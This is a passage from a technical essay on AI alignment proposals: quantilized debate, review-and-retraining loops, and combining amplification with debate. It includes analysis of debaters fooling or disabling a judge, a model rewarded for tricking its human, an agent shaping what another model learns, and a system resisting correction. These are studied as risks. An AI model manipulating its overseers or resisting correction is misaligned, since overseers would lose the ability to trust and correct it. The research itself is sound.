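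The experiment also provides little evidence about how the danger grows as q falls, because Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models a persuasion strategy but didn't generate millions of replies and select the one most likely to win. Kosoy's first premise remains plausible for utterances that disable judgment, but the result gives some reason to doubt that a judge can recognize a bad plan unaided. It also suggests an easy precaution: limiting the length and speed of the debaters' statements as well as q.

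### Winning by arguing to stop

According to Kosoy, the debater who wants to stop can win by presenting a plan better than continuing to loosen the limit. In the running example, the chance that this debater finds a good plan is 1 percent at q = 10⁻³, 10 percent at 10⁻⁴ and 99.99 percent at 10⁻⁵. If the judge recognizes a good plan and otherwise rules for continuing, about 89 percent of series will stop at 10⁻⁵. Nearly all the others will stop earlier because the debater was lucky, which does no harm since the judge already has a good plan.

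The mechanism works much worse if the first premise is false. Suppose good plans have a base probability of only 10⁻¹², while harmful utterances still have 10⁻⁹. At q = 10⁻⁸, the debater who argues for stopping has at best a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a good plan, but the chance of a harmful utterance may be one in ten. Without a plan to present, this debater has to persuade the judge on general grounds that the next limit is dangerous, because it can't safely prove this by showing the judge a Lovecraftian utterance. So although AQD can find a usable range if one exists, it may give no warning otherwise.

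Even when one debater has proposed a good plan, the other can promise that a looser limit would produce a better plan. The judge then has to compare a plan they can read with one that nobody has seen. In the example, loosening the limit from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ multiplies the upper bound on harm by ten and adds almost nothing to the chance of success, but neither debater knows these figures.

### Whether a weak debate can judge the next step

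If the base distribution imitates people, the judge at q = 1 hears an ordinary human argument about lowering q to 0.1. That is probably good enough, because the safety margin is widest then, and without AQD people would have to settle the question by an argument of the same quality.

With a uniform base distribution, the early debaters exchange random characters, so the judge has no arguments to evaluate. Developers would have to start the series near 10⁻³⁹⁶ on their own judgment, even though the debates were supposed to choose a safe limit for them.

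Later rulings are harder. Each debate is a little stronger than the one before, but the risk may grow faster than the debaters' understanding of it. A steel beam under increasing load usually bends before it breaks, but cast iron can snap without warning. If Lovecraftian utterances appear just as suddenly, debates under a strict limit will give no sign of them.

Kosoy's stopping rule partly avoids this difficulty, because the judge only has to recognize a plan that makes further risk unnecessary, not detect the danger itself. But a plan for dealing with AI risk may be as hard to check as the 1,024-step bridge analysis, and if the judge accepts a flawed one, the series ends at a safe limit with an unsafe plan.

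The rule is also cautious, since a single "no" stops the series. In the running example, getting from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸ takes three mistaken "yes" rulings in a row. If the judge makes a mistake in one debate out of ten and the mistakes are independent, this happens once in a thousand series. It happens far more often if the same misunderstanding affects all three rulings. A mistaken "no" does less harm, because developers can hold that debate again, but the stopping rule no longer offers protection if they repeat the debate until the judge says "yes".

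## Using repeated debates to revise the proxy and widen the base distribution

The repeated debates in AQD change only the limit q. The judge's standard for a good argument and the base distribution stay the same. A commenter who appears to be Vladimir Nesov replied to Kosoy that this doesn't address the main problem, because finding the best q achieves little if the judge's standard stops making sense in unfamiliar cases. The commenter wanted people to use debates to work out how their concepts apply to new cases, so that they could trust verdicts on a wider range of questions.

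### Two meanings of Goodharting

For Kosoy, Goodharting in debate means finding a bad answer that a debater can defend even when the opponent points out all its flaws. If such answers are harder to find than good ones, some values of q will give good answers. For Nesov, Goodharting happens when people optimize for what is "good" in situations where that word is undefined, uncertain or disputed. To avoid it, a system must optimize only within the scope of its proxy.

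Nesov's concern is whether the judge's ruling still tracks what people want when the case is unfamiliar. Kosoy replied that the proxy in debate is well-defined, because it is the judge's ruling. That is true in the sense that the judge will always rule one way or the other, but it doesn't resolve Nesov's concern. For example, a judge who has spent thirty years inspecting steel road bridges can rule on a footbridge made from an untried composite, but that ruling may no longer track what people want.

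Kosoy added that quantilization avoids the problem of cases outside the proxy's scope, if she had understood Nesov correctly. A quantilizer rarely produces statements that are very improbable under its base distribution, but a debate's question can fall outside the proxy's scope even if every statement in the debate is ordinary. Two inspectors arguing about the composite footbridge might discuss fatigue and safety margins exactly as they would for steel. These statements are common in the base distribution, so no limit on q would exclude them.

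Nesov thought that a base distribution learned from human debaters describes familiar situations reasonably well if developers filter out debates too strange to judge reliably. Such a filter would help in the footbridge case only if it considered the question as well as the statements.

### A mistake that no value of q removes

Kosoy asked Nesov to describe a concrete attack that her protocol would not stop. The protocol can also fail without an attacker. Suppose 30 percent of human arguments about a bridge ignore how its material ages, and the judge prefers these arguments because they are simpler. The opponent can bring up ageing, but the judge has always worked with painted steel and believes a good coating solves the problem.

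At q = 1, 30 percent of the debaters' arguments ignore ageing. At q = 0.5, 60 percent do, and at 0.3 or below, all do. Changing the limit within the rest of the series makes no difference. To fix the problem, developers have to change the judge's standard.

Kosoy could reply that the example breaks her assumption, since here a bad answer that survives criticism is easy to find. The disagreement is then about how often judges have such blind spots. Her argument that people are unlikely to write a deceptive plan doesn't settle this, because a plan can be bad without being deceptive, for example when its author and judge share a mistake.

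### Correcting the AI and correcting the standard

Nesov also noted that the proxy and the base distribution are hard to define, and that developers might lock in a flawed version of either. Nesov added that the system should be corrigible, meaning that people can still correct it or shut it down.

Designers have to decide what the system should do when optimization pushes it outside the proxy's scope. Nesov suggested that it could shut down, stop and ask its overseers, or try to return to situations the proxy covers. A system that tries to return would have a reason to prevent strange catastrophes, because these would also take the world outside the proxy's scope. But it might resist correction, for instance if the correction would lead to situations the proxy doesn't cover. Nesov thought that some form of oversight or amplification might make correction easier.

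Kosoy considers corrigibility an ill-posed concept and points out that developers can modify the AI between debates. This is a good answer to the worry that the AI will resist correction, but it doesn't help developers notice what needs correcting. If they trust coatings as much as the judge does, they will see no reason to change the system, even though they can.

### Is changing the base more general than changing q?

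Nesov also asked why anyone would adjust q in particular, since changing the base distribution and the proxy is "strictly more general". Kosoy thought this was false. She argued that no change of proxy and base could make an ordinary quantilizer equivalent to the extreme case, where a quantilizer always gives the single highest-scoring output.

Neither of them tested the claim with a construction, but a short one shows that Nesov was right if developers may use any base they like. Let Q be the distribution of outputs from any quantilizer, and let q′ be a setting that developers want to keep fixed. Pick an output z that scores lower than everything Q can produce, and define a new base D′ that draws from Q with probability q′ and gives z the rest of the time:

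D′(a) = q′Q(a) for every output a except z, and D′(z) = 1 − q′.

A quantilizer with setting q′ keeps the highest-scoring fraction q′ of D′. That fraction is exactly the part that came from Q, so the new quantilizer behaves the same as the old one.

For example, suppose an inspector would write the judge's favourite report once in 100,000 attempts. The new base gives this report a probability of one half and a blank page the other half. At q′ = 0.5, the quantilizer discards the blank page and always submits the favourite report, as a maximizer would. If no existing output scores low enough to serve as the blank page, developers can add one and give it the lowest score. Changing the base can also allow an output that used to have zero probability, which changing q cannot do.

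The construction makes the safety guarantee empty, however. A quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most the expected cost under its base, divided by q. If the blank page does no harm, the expected cost under D′ is q′E_Q[C], and the guarantee becomes

E_Q[C] ≤ q′E_Q[C]/q′ = E_Q[C].

This is true even if the favourite report is disastrous. To learn anything about its harm, developers have to go back to the inspector's own habits, where the guarantee allows 100,000 times the average harm.

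Kosoy's position therefore makes more sense as a claim about bases that people have an independent reason to trust. If the base has to match what inspectors actually write, a quantilizer at q′ = 0.5 can submit the favourite report at most once in 50,000 attempts, so it cannot become a maximizer.

Kosoy singled out q because it is hard to determine, while there are already concrete proposals for the proxy and the base distribution. That justifies calibrating q, but not leaving everything else fixed. Developers can safely revise the base distribution if they have new evidence that the revised version is rarely harmful. Nesov hoped to get such evidence from the debates.

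### A loop of debate, review and retraining

Nesov proposed learning from debates at the edge of the trusted range. Quantilized debaters would sometimes produce arguments slightly outside what people normally say, and people would extend the base distribution in the direction of the good ones. He did not write this out as a procedure. One way to do so starts with a standard of judgment U₀, a base distribution D₀ and a fixed q. In each round t:

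1. Developers choose questions slightly less familiar than those of the previous round.
2. Debaters quantilized at q against the base D_t argue about them, and the judge rules by the standard U_t.
3. Human reviewers study the transcripts with more time and better evidence than the judge had. They reject any transcript in which the wrong side won, and any that they can't assess.
4. Developers revise the judge's standard to avoid the mistakes that the reviewers found. This gives U_{t+1}.
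5. Developers retrain the model of human debaters on the accepted transcripts, which gives D_{t+1}.
6. If the reviewers can't assess many of the transcripts, the developers stop or return to more familiar questions.

For the bridge judge, the first round might concern steel footbridges, the second aluminium ones, and the third a composite that has been in use for a few years. In the third round, one debater relies on fatigue tables for steel and the other says that they don't apply. The judge sides with the first debater. The reviewers then order a laboratory test, find that the composite weakens much faster, and add a rule that claims about fatigue must be based on tests of the same material. The untried composite comes up only in the fourth round, after the judge has learned to ask for such tests.

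The new rule corrects one verdict and also specifies what "sound" means for a kind of bridge that the judge had never considered. The base distribution changes too, because arguments about composite tests, which inspectors very rarely made before, now appear regularly in the training data. Later debaters can use these arguments without a looser limit.

Most of the widening comes from the new questions and the reviewers' evidence. Retraining on high-scoring arguments doesn't widen the base distribution by itself, because arguments with zero probability never appear and low-scoring ones disappear. It only makes some rare arguments common. The loop resembles the cycle of amplification and distillation in amplified imitation, but it uses a debater's arguments, selected by verdict and review, instead of an assisted human's answers.

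### Six rounds without review

The loop is dangerous if developers keep the retraining but omit the review. The calculation below follows directly from the definition of a quantilizer, though it is not part of the exchange between Kosoy and Nesov.

Suppose the questions and the standard never change, nobody rejects any transcripts, and the retrained model copies the debaters perfectly. The first round keeps the highest-scoring outputs that together have probability q under D₀, and makes each of them 1/q times as likely:

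D₁(a) = D₀(a)/q.

The second round keeps the best share q of what remains. These outputs have a total probability of q² under D₀, and each is now 1/q² times as likely as it was originally. After n rounds,

Dₙ(a) = D₀(a)/qⁿ

for outputs in the top qⁿ of the original distribution, and zero for everything below. (An output exactly at the cutoff gets the remaining probability.) So n rounds at q are the same as one quantilizer at qⁿ. Ties don't affect the result if tied outputs always share their probability in proportion to the base.

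With q = 0.1, six rounds amount to a single quantilizer with q = one in a million. The developers may still believe that they have a mild system, because in every round it picked from the best tenth of its base. The limit loosens by a factor of ten per round without anyone deciding that it should, whereas in AQD a judge has to approve each loosening.

Suppose that harmful outputs have a probability of 10⁻⁹ under D₀ and that they all score very highly. After six rounds, their probability rises to one in 1,000. If imperfect copying also adds harmful outputs with a probability of 10⁻⁹ at each retraining, these additions contribute another 1.1 in 10,000 by the end. Nearly all of that comes from the first retraining, whose errors go through five more rounds.

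Revising the proxy between rounds changes which outputs survive, so the loop no longer matches a single quantilizer. But each round still multiplies an output's probability by at most 1/q, so after n rounds no output can be more than 1/qⁿ times as likely as it was at the start.

### Chaining steps without retraining

Kosoy's separate proposal, *Hippocratic timeline-driven learning*, chains short quantilized steps. "Hippocratic" refers to her principle that an AI should not leave its user worse off, by the user's own expectations, than if the user had acted alone.

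Taking several steps can be much safer than retraining several times if each step starts from what a person would do next. In the earlier example, where one bad move is enough to cause harm, the total probability of harm over six moves at q = 0.1 was at most 6 × 10⁻⁸. Six rounds of retraining without review allow a probability more than 16,000 times as high, because each round starts from the previous round's output instead of from what a person would do.

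This advantage disappears for harm that requires a bad choice at every step, since the factors then multiply in the same way. Returning the base to ordinary human behaviour at each step also prevents the system from getting better at producing arguments that people rarely think of. A loop of debates that retrains its base can get better at this, but it needs reviewers to control what the retraining spreads.

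### How much the reviewers have to catch

Let b_t be the probability of a bad transcript under D_t. After quantilization it is at most b_t/q. Suppose reviewers catch a share c of the bad transcripts, and developers replace each of these with one they know to be good. Then

b_{t+1} ≤ (1 − c)b_t/q.

In the worst case, the rate of bad transcripts stops growing only if (1 − c)/q is at most 1, so reviewers must catch at least a share 1 − q of the bad transcripts. This condition, like the calculation for unreviewed rounds, is not from the exchange. If developers discard the transcripts that reviewers catch without replacing them, the required share is very slightly higher.

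At q = 0.1, with a starting rate of 10⁻⁹, the results are:

| Share of bad transcripts caught | Change in the rate per round | Upper limit after six rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Ten times higher | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | Five times higher | About 1 in 64,000 |
| 90% | No change | 1 in a billion |
| 99% | Ten times lower | 1 in 10¹⁵ |

The rate still rises more than 15,000-fold if a reviewer catches half of the bad transcripts, and catching 90 percent only keeps it constant.

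Even so, a loop with good reviewers can keep the risk of harm low without making good answers less likely, which calibrating q cannot do. In the running example, a single quantilizer at q = 10⁻⁵ almost always gives a good answer but has a one-in-10,000 chance of giving a harmful one. Five rounds at q = 0.1 find good answers just as reliably, and if reviewers catch 90 percent of the harmful ones in each round, the risk stays at one in a billion.

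The difference is larger when good plans start at 10⁻¹² and harmful utterances at 10⁻⁹, which leaves AQD no usable value of q. With reviewers who catch 90 percent, twelve rounds could make a good plan nearly certain without increasing the risk, as long as good plans score well enough to survive every round. Nesov's suggestion therefore has an advantage, but it depends on the reviewers being that good.

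### Smaller steps and shared blind spots

Each review can catch a smaller share of bad transcripts if developers hold more rounds and select less strongly in each one. Twenty rounds at q = 0.5 apply about as much optimization as six rounds at q = 0.1, since both select roughly the best millionth. At q = 0.5, reviewers need to catch only half of the bad transcripts in each round to keep the rate at 10⁻⁹. If they catch half at q = 0.1, the rate rises to one in 64,000 after six rounds.

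This works only if a bad argument that gets past the reviewers once has the same chance of being caught the next time. Suppose reviewers catch 90 percent of the bad transcripts in the first round because they understand 90 percent of the kinds of mistake, and they never notice the rest. At q = 0.1, the unnoticed mistakes start at 10⁻¹⁰ and become ten times as common each round. After six rounds they reach one in 10,000, which is 100,000 times the figure for reviewers whose chances of catching a mistake are independent from round to round. Twenty rounds at q = 0.5 give about the same result.

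A revised standard can remove a whole kind of mistake. Once the judge requires fatigue tests of the same material, reports that ignore ageing score badly and fall below the cutoff, including those that the reviewers missed. But someone has to discover the problem first. In the bridge example, the laboratory test revealed it, and more careful reading of the transcript might never have done so. Reviewers therefore need evidence that the judge and the debaters did not have.

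A bad revision can be hard to undo. Suppose the reviewers require ten years of tests for any composite. Debaters who argue for a newer material then lose, their arguments drop out of the training data, and later reviewers never see the case against the rule. If developers make the original human arguments 1 percent of every new base, those arguments can return when the standard changes. Mixing them in hardly affects the growth rates in the table.

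### The cost and limits of review

To catch 90 percent of bad transcripts, reviewers have to read at least 90 percent of the transcripts used for retraining, unless they can tell which ones are likely to be bad. If each round uses 10,000 transcripts and each takes an hour to read, six rounds require at least 54,000 hours, or about 27 years of work for one person. A model could predict the reviewers' decisions, but like any other learned predictor in the system, it would need protection against daemons.

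Developers also need to know what share of bad transcripts the reviewers catch. When only one in a billion transcripts is naturally bad, they can't measure this without planting some. If reviewers catch all of 29 randomly chosen planted transcripts, developers can be 95 percent confident that the true share for transcripts of that kind is at least 90 percent. But developers can plant only mistakes they know how to make, so the result is little evidence about mistakes that nobody on the team would recognize.

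Lovecraftian utterances are the hardest for reviewers to catch, because a reviewer who reads one may stop reasoning just as the judge did and then approve the transcript. A colleague who hasn't read the transcript could check on the judge after each debate, perhaps by asking routine questions and comparing the answers with earlier ones. This might reveal a problem, but it could miss a subtle effect. For such utterances, developers should probably assume that reviewers catch nothing and keep the total factor 1/qⁿ small enough to be safe without review. Review is more promising for ordinary bad arguments, which people can recognize when they have enough time and evidence.

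### Language models that train on their own debates

Researchers already retrain language models on debates the models have generated, though usually to improve performance on reasoning problems. In most of this research, "debate" means that several copies of a model answer the same question, read each other's solutions and revise their own.

*Debate, Train, Evolve* (2025) trains a single model on records of such discussions, without needing the correct answers. The improved model can then join a new round. Repeating this process can also make a model drift from the base policy, its behaviour before training. Small models are especially likely to lose skills this way.

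*Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains one model both to solve problems alone and to make use of other solutions. The model first produces several solutions to a problem, then sees a selection of them and answers again. Training improves both the first answers and the later ones.

Multiagent finetuning (2025) starts with several copies of one model and trains each on different data from their discussions. Some copies specialize in producing answers and others in criticizing them. This keeps their reasoning more varied than training a single model on its own output does, and the group continues to improve for more rounds.

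Agreement among copies can be a useful training signal, but as a fixed proxy it has the same weakness as an unreviewed loop. If three copies each have a 60 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, independently of one another, the majority is right about 65 percent of the time. If each new model is trained to match the accuracy of the previous majority, accuracy reaches about 97 percent after five rounds. On a question where the copies start at 40 percent, it falls to about 3 percent. Training makes the model more confident in both cases, so agreement among the copies can't be used to distinguish them.

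None of the three systems has two debaters compete for a human judge's verdict or has people review the transcripts between rounds to revise a standard of judgment. Developers who want to try Nesov's loop can borrow the retraining methods, but they would still have to measure how many bad arguments human reviewers catch.

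## How debate and amplified imitation overlap, and a method that combines them

Forms of debate other than Nesov's loop also resemble amplified imitation. In her interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021), Barnes called debate closely related to iterated distillation and amplification. The schemes look so different mainly because amplified imitation distils by copying, while debate distils by rewarding wins. Much of this difference disappears when amplification uses reinforcement learning instead of imitation.

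### Choosing between two answers

In the setup Christiano describes, the model samples two answers to a question and a human marks one as better. The human can ask the model subquestions to decide between them. Training makes the model more likely to give answers the human prefers.

Suppose a human must decide whether the 1,024-step bridge analysis is sound, and the two possible answers are that it is sound and that step 617 is wrong. The human asks the model about step 617, learns that the step may use the wrong wind speed, looks up the right one and picks the second answer. A debate in which Alice defends the analysis and Bob attacks step 617 would be much the same.

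The main difference is in how the model produces the subanswers and what training rewards. Amplification trains the model on the subquestion as if somebody had asked it on its own. The model samples two answers about step 617, the human picks one with the help of further subquestions, and the model gets no reward for helping either of the two original answers. In debate, Alice and Bob discuss step 617 to win the argument about the whole analysis, and the verdict determines the reward or penalty for everything they said along the way.

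This affects how easily developers can keep a model myopic, meaning that it ignores the consequences of its answers. Hubinger notes that rewarding a model for a single answer is compatible with myopia. A debater has to take into account at least the rest of the debate, so it may have a reason to phrase a claim vaguely to make it harder to attack later.

Who leads the discussion matters less. The debaters usually lead in debate, but in amplification the human can let the model lead by asking it, "What subquestion should I ask next?" The choice of subquestion still affects what the model learns, because a random path down the bridge tree reaches step 617 only once in 1,024 attempts, while Bob goes straight there. Christiano said this was his main argument for debate in 2015.

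Hubinger says that, in theory, amplification trained on approval can settle questions in NP, while debate with cross-examination can settle questions in the much larger class NEXP. He adds that this difference may matter little in practice, since no real model is arbitrarily strong.

### A search made of imitation

Imitation doesn't reliably distinguish the two schemes either, since the humans in HCH could search for the highest-rated report. Christiano describes a way of splitting tasks that makes training do this search. When asked for a bridge report, the human gets two from the model, generates a third at random, rates all three and submits the best. The model then learns to copy the submitted report.

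If the copying is perfect, the ratings are consistent, and each of the model's two reports is as good as the best of N random ones, then the human's choice is as good as the best of 2N + 1. Starting from a model that contributes nothing, the equivalent number of random reports goes 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, reaching 2ⁿ − 1 after n rounds, or 1,048,575 after twenty.

A search of that size would almost certainly find the one report in 100,000 that fools the judge, even though nobody compares more than three reports and every training step is pure imitation. Christiano calls this way of splitting a task dangerous in the same way as reinforcement learning, and wants one that doesn't introduce the same optimization.

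The training signal is therefore only part of what separates the methods, but it does determine what the human has to do:

| Method | Training signal | What the model has an incentive to do | What the human must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplified imitation | Distance between the model's answer and the assisted human's | Answer as the assisted human would | Complete answers, and a way of splitting the question that leads to them |
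| Amplification with reinforcement learning | The assisted human's choice between two answers | Give the answer that the human will prefer | A comparison, and subquestions that inform it |
| Debate | The verdict | Win, including by exposing the opponent's errors | A verdict on the transcript |

The human's task generally gets easier further down the table, since people can often recognize a good answer they could not have written. Hubinger therefore expects approval to be a richer training signal than imitation, though he notes that a strong language model could also provide a fairly informative measure of the distance between two answers.

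Developers can further reduce the human's part in debate by using a language model as the judge, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton do in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. People still design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the protocol. Alice proposes a solution to a mathematics problem, Bob criticizes it, and the judge decides whether Alice was right. After training, developers keep only Alice's first response.

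Brown-Cohen and Kenton end up with a model that answers directly, as in amplified imitation. The methods differ in how reliable the intermediate statements have to be. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that Bob may lie, so long as his attacks make Alice's first response more accurate. Amplified imitation needs truthful replies from the model, because the human builds an answer from them and the model then learns to copy that answer.

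### Debates between assisted humans

If the methods differ mostly in their training signal, developers can use both signals at once, as *Synthesizing amplification and debate* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes. The debaters are copies of Amp(M), a human with access to the model M. Each debate produces a reward from the verdict and a set of answers by assisted humans that M can learn to imitate.

Hubinger wants training to end at HCH, and he adds the reward to help M get there. A commenter suggested two reasons for adding a reward. A task such as a video game might suit reinforcement learning, or M might be unable to copy the human perfectly, and a reward could then guide it towards less harmful mistakes. Hubinger confirmed that he had the second in mind.

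He lists three things to train on and leaves open how to combine them. The simplest version is a weighted sum:

L = w·L_im + (1 − w)·L_deb + c·L_cat

- L_im is the imitation loss. For every question x that somebody put to Amp during the debate, it measures the distance d(M(x), Amp(M′)(x)) between M's own answer and the assisted human's, and takes the average. M′ is a copy of M that developers update at regular intervals.
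- L_deb is the debate loss, which is −1 for the winner's side and +1 for the loser's, so lowering it means winning.
- L_cat is the probability that M will cause a catastrophe, as Amp(M) estimates it with the help of tools for inspecting the model.
- w is a number from 0 to 1, and c sets the weight of the safety check.

When w = 1, M trains only on imitation and the safety check, and when w = 0, it learns only from winning. Developers can start with w anywhere from 0 to 1 and change it during training, which Hubinger calls annealing. He would mostly move w towards 1, so that the reward for winning helps M early on but no longer affects where training ends up.

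Debate length gives a second way to move between the schemes. After each argument, an assisted human decides whether it answers the question well enough. If debates always stop after one argument, there is no opponent and M learns only by imitation. Hubinger likes this because the method would use debate only where imitation alone isn't producing good answers.

### One training step

Suppose developers draw the question "Does the bridge analysis support its conclusion?" from the training set. The step then runs as follows:

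1. A human opens for the first side. The human asks M about each chapter in turn and writes: "Yes. The calculations in every chapter are correct."
2. A human with access to M judges whether this is enough, and says no.
3. The second side's human asks M what each chapter assumes, and writes: "No. Chapter two assumes steel and chapter five assumes concrete."
4. The judge says that this is enough, which ends the debate.
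5. The judge decides which side's arguments helped more, and picks the second.
6. Developers adjust M.

In this step, people ask Amp five questions: two requests for an argument, two about whether to stop, and one about who won. Let d range from 0, for answers that mean the same, to 1, for answers with nothing in common. If M alone would have answered four of the questions as the assisted humans did, but would have missed the conflict between the chapters, L_im is 1/5, or 0.2. Lowering L_im teaches M to notice the conflict without help.

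The reward applies to the replies M gave the two debaters. In a later description of this family of methods, Hubinger treats M's replies to the human as moves in a game, scored by how well the human does. M therefore becomes more likely to list assumptions when a debater asks for help, and less likely to report only that the arithmetic is right. The debate record includes a trace of how M and the humans arrived at each argument, so a debater can also search it for signs that something is wrong with M.

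The imitation and reward signals partly conflict. Imitation trains M to copy both the losing opening statement and the winning reply, while the reward discourages the replies that led to the losing statement. The conflict should shrink if training goes well. Once M's answers include the assumptions of each chapter unprompted, the human who opens the next debate will probably mention the steel and the concrete straight away, and the judge will stop the debate there.

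A commenter on *Synthesizing amplification and debate* pointed out that a debate continues until an assisted human is satisfied, which may never happen early in training, while M is weak. A fixed limit on the number of arguments would solve that. The commenter also doubted that the reward would teach the two sides to oppose each other, since M might learn to give whatever answer convinces the judge, whichever side it is on. That would be fine when the answer is right, but debate helps with a wrong answer only if one side attacks it.

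Hubinger says that rewarding M for its effect on a human could make M clearer, because M has to present information in a form the human can use, or it could encourage M to trick the human. The reward would also make myopia harder to verify. He describes an alternative with two models. An agent learns from the reward, and M learns to imitate Amp(M) and to tell the human whatever the human needs to predict the agent's actions. Developers then discard the agent and keep M, which never received the reward. But the agent could still do harm before then, for instance by choosing its actions to influence what M learns.

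### A robot that learns to fail

The case for adding a reward depends on what happens when M can't copy the human exactly. *Against mimicry*, an essay by Christiano on Arbital, gives an example in which an imperfect copy does much worse than the human.

A human shows a robot how to stack blocks. The human succeeds 95 percent of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over in almost exactly the way the human does. By most natural measures, the best imitation is to fail every time. A robot that always fails has a KL divergence of about 3 nats from the human, because it always does what the human does one time in twenty. A robot that ever stacks the blocks slowly has an infinite divergence, because the human never does that.

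What people want is the slow stack, which no human demonstrated. A reward for stacked blocks could teach it, as long as the weight on imitation isn't too high. Suppose the imitation loss is the share of attempts in which the robot fails to match the human, so it is 0.95 for a robot that always fails and 1 for one that always stacks slowly. If a stacked pile earns a reward of 1 and a fallen one earns nothing, the weighted losses are:

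- Always fail: 0.95w
- Always stack slowly: w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1

Stacking slowly gives the lower loss whenever w is below 1/1.05, or about 0.95. Above that, the robot does better by failing on purpose.

This is a problem for Hubinger's plan to end training at w = 1. The robot would learn to stack the blocks while the reward counts and then unlearn it as the reward fades. He acknowledges a version of the problem when he says the reward helps only if success at the task correlates closely with imitating HCH well. A small permanent reward might prevent this, but training would then no longer end exactly at HCH. The distance measure could also count a slow stack as closer to a fast one than a fallen pile is, but someone would then have to decide which differences matter for every kind of task.

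### When a human carries out the advice

The hope for debate is that self-play will reach an equilibrium in which honest arguments win. Another objection to the combined method, raised by a commenter, is that it may not reach this equilibrium, because the arguments pass through humans who don't behave like players in a zero-sum game.

The commenter's example is rock-paper-scissors, where the best strategy is to play each move a third of the time. Suppose a model advises a human who follows advice to play rock or scissors, but who dislikes paper and plays rock instead a third of the time when told to play paper. Let r, p and s be the probabilities with which the model recommends each move. The human then plays

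- rock with probability r + p/3,
- paper with probability 2p/3,
- scissors with probability s.

For each of these to equal 1/3, p must be 1/2, s must be 1/3 and r must be 1/6, so the best advice for this human is paper half the time, scissors a third of the time and rock a sixth of the time. If the model recommended the three moves equally, the human would play rock 44 percent of the time, and an opponent who always played paper would win more games than they lost, by a margin of one ninth of all games.

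Correcting for the human's habit is good advice, but it conflicts with imitation. The imitation loss trains M to output what the human ends up playing, which is each move a third of the time. M cannot satisfy both signals, because winning requires it to recommend paper half the time, while matching the human requires it to recommend paper a third of the time.

Imitation by itself does even worse here. If M starts with equal advice and copies the human's moves in every round, the share of paper falls by a third each time, from 33 percent to 22, then 15, and to under 1 percent after ten rounds. The human's mild bias against paper becomes nearly total in M, which ends up recommending rock about two-thirds of the time and scissors about one-third. An opponent who always plays paper then wins about two games in three.

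Hubinger replied that he wasn't very worried, since he mostly wants the method to end at amplification rather than debate. He also expected that M and Amp(M) would usually become nearly the same, so developers who moved the weight towards debate could still recover debate's equilibrium. That can't happen with this human, because M and Amp(M) agree only if M never recommends paper, while the equilibrium requires recommending paper half the time.

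The commenter had already suggested a better defence, which is that amplification assumes a human with access to M does better than M alone. The human in the example does worse because they add only a mistake to the advice, so people should not have trusted them with amplification. This is fair for rock-paper-scissors, but it is harder to decide which real debaters to trust. An engineer may improve most of M's arguments and still avoid one kind, such as a dull but decisive point about the building code.

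Training M mainly on the verdict and then deploying it without the human can also cause problems, because advice that M has adapted to one human's habits works only through that human. In the example, M's advice is perfect for its human but is a poor strategy on its own. An opponent who always plays scissors beats it half the time and loses to it a sixth of the time.

### Starting from imitation or ending with it

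Autocalibrated quantilized debate (AQD), with a base distribution learned from human debaters, also combines imitation and debate, but it runs in nearly the opposite direction from Hubinger's method. Kosoy starts with pure imitation at q = 1 and strengthens the search for winning arguments until a judge rules that it should stop. Hubinger uses the debate reward during training and, in the version he prefers, fades it out until only imitation is left. A flaw in the judge can therefore affect AQD's final answer directly, while in Hubinger's version it can do so only if M has already learned its effects and the humans who consult M keep passing them on.

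The drawback is that the finished model is meant only to match HCH. If no tree of humans would produce a certain argument, training no longer encourages M to use it once the reward fades. AQD can make a rare human argument common, but it would not help the block-stacking robot if training had already removed slow stacking. If the robot still stacked slowly once in a thousand attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 that scores the result would stack slowly every time.

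Hubinger also mentions a version closer to Kosoy's, in which M maximizes the reward but must stay within a fixed distance of HCH. He says that its safety would depend on how developers measure the distance and on whether HCH is still safe after small changes. Suppose M may depart from the assisted human's answer in 1 percent of cases. As under a KL limit, M could then use the whole allowance on one harmful answer that the human would almost never give. A quantilizer could not do this, so it protects better against rare disasters. But a quantilizer with q = 0.1 discards nine-tenths of what the human would say, which the 1 percent rule would never permit, so the rule protects ordinary behaviour better.

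Developers could also combine the two proposals by using assisted humans as AQD's base. In the running example, a debater needs q = 10⁻⁵ to find a good plan reliably, which allows up to a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful utterance. If help from M made good plans a hundred times more common without changing how often harmful utterances occur, q = 10⁻³ would be enough, and the maximum chance of a harmful utterance would fall to one in a million.

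The condition about harmful utterances is hard to check, because ordinary conversation is weak evidence about people who repeat a model's suggestions, especially if the model was rewarded for influencing a judge. A model trained only by imitation would be safer to get help from, provided it could imitate people well enough to be useful.

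## What it costs to imitate people well enough

A safe training method is of little use unless it is competitive, and Hubinger distinguishes two kinds of competitiveness. A method is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use it without losing that lead. It is performance-competitive if the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI for. For a developer who is a year ahead, amplified imitation isn't training-competitive if it takes two years longer than ordinary training, however good the result. If it takes only a month longer but the system can only check bridge designs, not produce them, it may not be performance-competitive.

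In 2020, Hubinger expected imitating human language to be training-competitive for mainly intellectual tasks, such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control. He also saw a risk that training wouldn't happen to produce models transparent enough to inspect, in which case the inspectors might never be able to approve one. The model also has to find a more compact way to do the work of the people and models it copies, because using as much computation as the whole 2,047-person bridge tree for every answer would be impractical.

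Performance depends on what HCH can do. According to Hubinger, amplified imitation should be competitive if people can always split a task they can't solve into easier ones. This only has to be true of the people who provide the training data, and developers can select and train those people.

### One bit or a whole transcript

Kosoy's main objection to amplified imitation concerns training. AQD needs a model that predicts verdicts, while amplified imitation needs one that reproduces what a human writes. A yes-or-no verdict contains at most one bit of information. A text of 2,000 tokens is about 1,500 words long and contains roughly 8,000 bits, if English carries about one bit per character. Many of those bits encode choices such as whether the inspector writes "beam" or "girder". Kosoy describes human output as a high-dimensional signal of which only a much smaller part matters, and nobody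 knows in advance which part. An imitator therefore uses capacity on irrelevant detail.

Suppose each token an imitator writes has a 0.1 percent chance of being an error, meaning something the human would not have written, and that errors are independent. The chance that a 2,000-token transcript contains no errors is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 13.5 percent. For 90 percent of transcripts to be error-free, the imitator could make only about one error per 19,000 tokens. By comparison, a system that predicts verdicts has to be right only once per debate.

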